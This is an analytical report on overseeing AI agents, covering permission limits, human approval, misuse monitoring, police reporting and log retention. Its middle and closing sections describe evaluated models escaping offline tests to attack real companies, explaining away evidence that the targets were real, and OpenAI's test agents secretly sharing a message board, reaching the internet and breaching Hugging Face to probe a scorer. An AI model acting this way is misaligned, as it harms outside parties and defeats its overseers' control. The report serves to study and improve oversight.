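- 5 dollars of staff time for each change that someone has to enter again
- 1,000 dollars for each hour offline
- 50 dollars for a parcel sent to the wrong address
- 10 dollars for each customer whose details go to a stranger

An agent with full permissions can delete every customer record with one command. If the only backup is 90 days old and the shop is offline for 30 hours, staff have to re-enter 9,000 changes, which costs 45,000 dollars in labor, and the shop loses another 30,000 in sales. A nightly backup that the agent can't reach would reduce this to one day's changes and perhaps three hours offline. An agent with limited permissions can't delete anything. It can open one customer's record at a time and change only the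 address, so the most harm it can do with one command is to send a parcel to the wrong house or one customer's details to the wrong person.

| Set-up | Loss from one wrong deletion or change | Loss from one wrong disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Full permissions, old backup only | 75,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| Full permissions, nightly backup out of reach | 3,500 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| One record at a time, same nightly backup | 50 dollars | 10 dollars |

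If the limited permissions take 40 hours to set up at 100 dollars an hour, and create four extra requests a day for staff at 5 dollars each, they cost 11,300 dollars in the first year. If the shop has only the old backup, the limits pay for themselves when the yearly chance of a mass deletion is above about 15 per cent. Once the shop has the nightly backup, preventing mass deletions would not justify the limits by itself unless there would otherwise be more than three a year.

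The risk of disclosure can justify limiting what the agent can read and send, because a backup can't retrieve data that has been sent out. These limits are worth their cost if the yearly chance of a mass disclosure is above about 2.3 per cent. So the shop should buy the separate backup first, then add the limits. The figures are invented, but the same order applies wherever a leak costs far more than a restoration.

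Permission limits and nightly backups don't catch an error that builds up slowly. If the agent misreads every address in the same way, each change stays within its permissions, and the nightly backup copies the mistakes. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation, which could get the run to finish by dropping the diagnostic that showed something was wrong. Keeping several weeks of backups and having someone check a sample of the agent's work both help.

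### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Expert operators make the same kind of mistake. Developers test how well their models can hack with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the model's safeguards against hacking to measure what it can do, so safety depends mostly on keeping the test away from the internet.

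In 2026 that separation failed in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that works for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed the first three cases below. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes in detail a fourth case, which Anthropic added on 9 September.

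Meta confirmed a case in August (Fortune, 2026), which Mann described in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google confirmed three on 18 September (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI also had one, in a test separate from the Hugging Face attack (Willison, 2026).

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
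| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security firm's leaked credentials | The public registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Took over a third party's machine with a password it found in a file | It used up its token budget, the cap on how much text it could process |
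| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Breached a company and changed its internal systems | Not publicly known |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Entered three companies by guessing passwords or using credentials from a public repository | It stopped after recognising that the companies were real |

Irregular ran the environments and so controlled the network. Anthropic wrote the prompt telling Claude it had no internet access, and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to Gizmodo. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

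Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, which helps explain how one side could leave a connection open while the other assumed it was shut. Irregular was best placed to close it, but each developer should also have checked, because it was running its own model without the usual safeguards. The check takes little effort. Before each run, a script on the test machine tries to load an outside website, and the test doesn't start if the page loads.

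The two companies' accounts still conflict. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of the first three cases. Irregular also says its instructions gave the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. The second disagreement may be partly about wording, since a prompt can include an address without forbidding the model to look elsewhere. The first is harder to explain, and The Record noted that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating Anthropic's four cases.

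The error went unnoticed for months partly because it rarely had any effect. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary alarms also go off constantly during a hacking test, because its logs are full of hacking. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring would have helped. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first review also missed the January case, because its search skipped a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

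Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It withdrew that view in September, after finding that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless steps to finish the task. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, then reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

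Google was reassured that Gemini had stopped, and gave that as its reason for not disclosing the cases at the time (Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*). But Gemini had already entered three companies' systems. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Operators shouldn't rely on a model to detect a missing barrier.

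Any agent should have a working way to report failure and stop, which takes almost no effort to provide. In the January case, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times, then looked for other routes and found the open connection. Some security experts go further, telling Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that such tests need an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. An air gap would prevent this error but make tests less realistic, which seems an acceptable trade-off for most of them. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, says that contracts define what a test may target but don't require anyone to verify the environment. It argues that customers should be able to find out later whether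 a faulty set-up affected their runs.

### Asking a person first

The usual safeguard for an irreversible action is to require a person's approval, but research on how people use automated advice suggests that this is less reliable than it seems. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of studies on the tendency to defer to a machine, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

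*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to below 50 per cent, so expertise reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but doesn't eliminate it.

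Frequent requests also wear people down. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of the alerts may be irrelevant and most of the requests harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But people who almost always have good reason to approve a request get little practice at refusing one.

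Warnings can work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to web browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites, but less than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing.

Human approval works best when few actions require it. A reviewer who has an hour a day for 300 requests can spend 12 seconds on each. If only three of those actions are irreversible and the rest can run under limited permissions without review, the reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each of the three.

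The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. If Crane had received a request from Cursor to delete a test volume to fix a credential problem, he might well have agreed. He would probably have refused if Railway's own system had shown him that the volume held live data and every recent backup. Similarly, an automated monitor at Anthropic that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Requests should therefore show facts from the database or the host, and either leave out the agent's argument or put it last.

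DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver. Likewise, someone other than the employee waiting for the agent to finish should approve an irreversible step. An institution can also test reviewers by occasionally sending them a fake request that they should refuse and counting how many they approve. Reviewers may resent this, but without it nobody knows whether they're reading the requests.

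### Tying an agent to a person

An employee about to delete a database knows they could lose their job for it. DeBardeleben points out that an AI agent has no job to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Those consequences can reach the right person only if somebody knows whose agent it was. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identity for tying each action of an AI system to a human, and compare it to the checks banks make on customers.

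A company can limit what a careless operator breaks by giving each agent its own account instead of a borrowed password, and by recording who is responsible for it. That person needs the power to switch the agent off, and the company has to name a replacement when that person leaves. Separate accounts also let an engineer cut off one agent without stopping the others.

Agents are harder to identify when they come from another company. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and is authorised, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that links each agent to a legal person. This would help a company that finds someone else's agent in its systems, but only if the agent is registered. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have agents running without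 official approval, and careless operators are the least likely to register theirs. Companies could get around this by issuing access tokens only to registered agents.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts some of these habits into law for deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer also has to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must also tell people when the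 system helps make decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Many careless operators would never notice Article 26 of the EU AI Act. An agent that writes code or changes delivery addresses is not normally high-risk, so the article would not have covered Lemkin or PocketOS even if they had been in Europe. The article also doesn't mention backups or narrow permissions. Deployers must use them only if the provider's instructions say so, and a careless deployer may not read the instructions. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but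 a small firm that has never met an inspector probably won't think about them.

The article could still affect such a firm through its supplier. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to make those people aware of automation bias. A provider that ships its product with logging on and irreversible actions blocked, and requires customers to name an overseer to complete setup, would handle much of a careless customer's compliance.

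## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

A malicious operator who has passed the identity check won't limit his own agent. The developer can still detect the misuse and cut off his access, but only if it keeps some record of his activity and has people to judge what the software flags.

### From a flag to a police report

The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's automated systems scan conversations as they happen and pass serious cases to an employee. If a case involves violence against others, the employee assesses whether the user poses an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls about reporting cases to the police (HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*).

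| Step | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a conversation | Software | During the conversation |
| Refuse, warn or briefly suspend | Mostly software | At once |
| Review the flag | An employee of the developer | Depends on the queue |
| Ban the account | Usually an employee | When the review ends |
| Tell other developers | The developer's investigators | Whenever they choose, where sharing is voluntary |
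| Tell the police | Senior or specialist staff | Within about two months in the Florida case below |

Warnings are useful for people who might still stop. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced in November 2026 that users who ask ChatGPT for sexual images of children see a warning that directs them to specialist help, and their accounts are suspended for 24 hours. Repeat offenders are banned permanently.

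Developers ban organised groups outright. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists some that OpenAI removed, including romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Several accounts used ChatGPT alongside other tools, so the ban removed only one of their tools, and they could look for a replacement from another developer.

Developers can warn each other about misuse. OpenAI (2025) names two industry channels: the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up to work on safety, and the Tech Coalition, in which technology companies cooperate on child protection. Sharing warnings makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because the customer could lose every other supplier too. A developer should therefore pass on what the account did, and the recipient should check its own records before banning anyone.

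An AI company's report to law enforcement can lead to an arrest. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office, which checked that the woman was safe and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays the story from USA Today, says such reports from OpenAI are still rare. The police also had screenshots that the woman had saved, and most threats made to a chatbot don't have a witness who can supply that kind of evidence.

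### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.095 per cent, or about 1 in 1,050

Although the detector sounds excellent, nearly all of its alerts are false. It still narrows the search about a thousandfold, so it is useful for choosing what people should read.

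If each alarm takes five minutes to read, the day's alarms take about 834 hours. That requires 104 people a day on eight-hour shifts, or a staff of 146 if each works five days a week. Suppose these reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and clear 99 per cent of the false alarms. Suppose also that specialists with the same error rates then spend an hour on each remaining case.

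| Stage | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in a million |
| After the detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| After the first reviewers | 8.6 | 100 | About 1 in 13 |
| After the specialists | 7.7 | 1 | About 9 in 10 |

The second stage needs only 14 specialists a day. A developer that called the police after the first review would be wrong about 12 times out of 13. One that waited for the specialists would usually be right, but would miss almost a quarter of the dangerous conversations. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the specialists make different mistakes from the first reviewers and that someone who reads a thousand harmless conversations for every dangerous one stays alert. Clinicians overrode most of their drug alerts, which suggests that reviewers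 would stop paying close attention too.

Automatic bans look like a bad policy on these numbers. The developer would ban about 10,000 harmless users a day, or up to 3.65 million a year, to remove roughly 3,500 dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes people who bring up violence because of the news, a story they are writing or something that frightened them, and many of the harmless users banned would be people like these.

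Milder responses can be automatic because a mistake harms the user less. In October 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs of violence (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). If the system flags a crime novelist by mistake, the novelist gets a vaguer answer but keeps the account.

It is usually better to reduce false alarms before trying to catch more misuse. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent would find one extra dangerous conversation every two or three days, while halving the false alarms would free 52 of the 104 reviewers. The Indian Express reports that in early tests with partners, OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, so a flag was about twice as likely to be right.

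### The GTG-1002 campaign

An espionage campaign gives a detector more evidence than a single conversation does. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

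The operators had lied to Claude about the purpose of the job, so the model's refusals didn't stop them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack lasted so long. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, Claude had searched the databases and sorted the results by intelligence value.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Banning the first account right away alerts the group and may make its other accounts harder to find. But waiting would have let the group keep using Claude to attack companies, so Anthropic's choice seems right.

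The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but probably not all of its intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Only the victims could remove that access, so the warning helped them more than the bans did.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. It estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed and pattern of the requests. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly autonomous attack. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, is more cautious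 than Anthropic about who was responsible and records a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, and that omission matters more for judging its monitoring. MITRE places the campaign in September 2025, which would mean that Anthropic caught it within a couple of weeks. One detected campaign also can't show how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers dozens of groups, so the company is at least finding more than the occasional one.

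The group was also using a model on Anthropic's terms, through accounts that Anthropic could close. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use and found that commercial technology already supported fifteen of them. This finding applies only if whoever runs the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself.

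### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she had discussed firearms and mass shootings with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026.

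OpenAI had banned one of her accounts eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some employees had urged the company to alert the authorities.

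She had a second account. OpenAI runs a system to catch banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the police had named her, as CP24 (2026) reports. OpenAI then shared the account with the police.

The first failure is harder to judge than the second. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide in June without knowing what would happen in February, and a report might have led to nothing. But Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that Mother Jones also found that the conversations on the banned account concerned an attack on a well-known shopping mall. A named target makes the decision not to report much harder to defend. The second failure is plain, because OpenAI had built a system to catch such accounts and it missed this one.

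A ban can also make things worse if nobody outside the developer knows about it. The developer may lose sight of the person, and her intentions may not have changed. When reviewers ban someone for planning violence, they should ask what she is likely to do without the account and whether anyone else could notice.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the software flags users.

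Narcity reports that by late September OpenAI was in direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. The AI minister's office said it was too early to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still examining the company's practices.

OpenAI then announced that it had made more than 200 reports to police forces between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. The total could reflect better judgment, a lower threshold or more violent conversations. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. It would be more useful if it showed how many cases staff reviewed, how many people they banned for violence without telling the police,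 and how often a report to police led to action.

### Whether the law should require a report

Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains that Canadian privacy law allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose personal information when it sees a risk of significant harm. OpenAI therefore chose its own threshold. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that letting AI developers decide for themselves what counts as a safe framework is risky. A legal duty to report would give every developer the same minimum. It would also remove the temptation to withhold reports for fear of losing customers.

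Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is wary of such a duty. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, added that developers already hold very sensitive information and that compulsory sharing would worsen existing worries about surveillance. Some people might also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts when a calm reply or a helpline number could help.

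Geist's comparison with email is persuasive about privacy, but a chatbot answers messages rather than just carrying them. A developer whose model has helped somebody think through an attack therefore has a stronger reason to act than an email company that only delivered the text.

For decades, banks have had to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. They can face heavy penalties for missing one but seldom face consequences for an unnecessary report. If an AI developer worked under similar rules, with a fine of 1 million dollars for each dangerous conversation it failed to report and a cost of 100 dollars for each report, it would save money by reporting anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Every alarm in the earlier example exceeds that threshold, so the cheapest policy would be to send all 10,000 to the police each day without reading them. If each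 took an hour to review, they would occupy 1,250 officers, and about one in a thousand would be useful.

YouTube made a similar argument at the Southport Inquiry. Its head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, said the authorities would be "inundated" if it reported all the hate speech it removed (LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). YouTube has an interest in avoiding the extra work, and a duty to report could cover far less than all hate speech. But the point about volume still applies to any rule that penalizes companies for failing to report and not for filing useless reports.

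Online services already report child abuse images on a large scale. American law requires them to report such material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times its quarterly rate of police referrals over violence. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, so a reviewer can often decide by looking at it. A violent conversation takes more judgment because it may be a plan, a story or someone venting, which is a reason not to apply the same reporting rules to it.

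Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, is more cautious. It would require chatbot companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm themselves or others, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and penalties could reach 20 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*). A company could defend itself by showing due diligence, so it would have less reason to report everything.

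The bill was still before Parliament in October, when Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) listed protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect. Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Geist would prefer a separate law on AI transparency (2026, *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police*). OpenAI has told a Californian court hearing lawsuits over the shooting that a psychotherapist's duty to warn shouldn't apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

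A narrow duty to report seems better than either extreme. The law could require a trained person to review any flagged threat to life within a day, and to report it if they believe it is credible, even when no date is known. Inspectors would penalise a company for failing to review cases or for ignoring its own reviewers' conclusions, but not for every wrong judgement. The police would have to tell developers which reports helped, because otherwise nobody could improve the threshold for reporting.

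### Whose logs, and for how long

None of this works if the developer has already deleted the conversation. Many businesses want zero data retention so that nobody can read their conversations later. Banks and law firms, for instance, hold information that outsiders may not be allowed to see. Even under such agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks and makes exceptions to meet legal obligations and combat misuse. But an investigator who has only a stored result can't read the conversation that led to it.

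On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for businesses that had zero-retention agreements (Anthropic). Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and then deletes it can't detect the whole pattern. The company also said it never trains its models on business data without permission.

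Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after businesses objected, as Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. It sends alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

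Anthropic says this combines the privacy of zero retention with monitoring. The claim is fair if it means that Anthropic doesn't hold the data, but the customer still has logs that a thief or a court could obtain. According to The Stack, customers store these logs under their own retention policies, so how far back an investigator can look may depend on the customer.

The arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank employee's password and uses Claude to attack another company, the bank wants to know, and its own security staff can recognise unusual behaviour better than Anthropic could. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to assign staff to review the alerts. A large bank can do that, but a smaller firm may carelessly leave the alerts unread, and malicious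 use could then go unnoticed.

Sending alerts only to the customer works badly when the customer is the malicious operator, because the warning goes to the person misusing the AI. Anthropic would then have to rely on the checks it made before admitting the customer. To reduce this risk, the software could notify Anthropic, without sharing the conversation, whenever a customer leaves a serious alert unanswered for a set number of days. An outside reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, could then look at the logs.

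Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Until the system reached them, those customers' use went without the monitoring over time that Anthropic had called necessary in June. OpenAI had announced its own approach in August, Private Safety Processing, which Willing describes as a way to monitor for safety without keeping prompts and outputs.

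Keeping logs for thirty days would cover Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002 but not the eight months between OpenAI's ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Keeping everyone's conversations for a year to catch cases like Tumbler Ridge would expose millions of harmless ones to theft and to snooping by employees. A better rule would delete ordinary logs after a month and keep longer only those that a human reviewer has judged dangerous, with a set date when someone must justify keeping them further.

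## Restraining the company that holds the controls

Access tiers, permission limits and monitoring all rely on the developer. It decides which customers to admit, keeps most of the logs, and can switch off its own safeguards when testing a model. When it runs its own models, it can be as careless as any other operator. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

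### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. As is usual in such tests, it had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were accidentally impossible.

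OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

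Many of the agents could already get the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into four other companies' services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

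OpenAI had several chances to prevent this.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
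| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service and closed the known holes; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in that Hugging Face had announced the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

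Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. On 27 June responders identified the agents' message board but let the run continue. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage still didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a break-in to one piece of software and repaired it. The research model had been training while the board was in use, and within about a day of the restart its agents had built another one.

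OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages and reaching the internet since May, which makes it hard to accept the company's description of the attack as the result of a rare combination of events. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

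Almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked Wijk and colleagues to study the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the study. So outsiders have checked the agents' actions much more closely than the managers'.

### What OpenAI paused and shelved

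OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found a version they had missed. A company can't reliably stop a model if it doesn't know where all the copies are.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but judged its new safeguards good enough to release the model (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

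Containment failed again within three weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra.

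These decisions delayed OpenAI's research and probably cost it a lot of money, so they are evidence that a company can stop itself after a scare. But OpenAI chose when each pause began and what counted as safe enough to restart. A company under more financial pressure, or one responding to a less embarrassing incident, might choose differently.

### Giving someone the power to stop

People running a test want it to finish. If they also decide whether an alert is serious, they will tend to treat unclear alerts as minor. Separation of duties gives that decision to somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the test or the launch. Banks do the same when they forbid traders to approve their own risk limits.

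Suppose that stopping a test for a day costs 200,000 dollars and a break-in would cost 50 million. The company should stop the test whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.4 per cent. An alert with a 1 per cent chance of being real therefore justifies a stop, although 99 out of 100 such stops will be unnecessary. A safety officer whose job is to prevent break-ins will find that easier to accept than a research manager who answers for the lost days.

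After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now requires its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (OpenAI). This improves on the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Control over restarts matters as much as the power to stop, because testing resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over the shared service.

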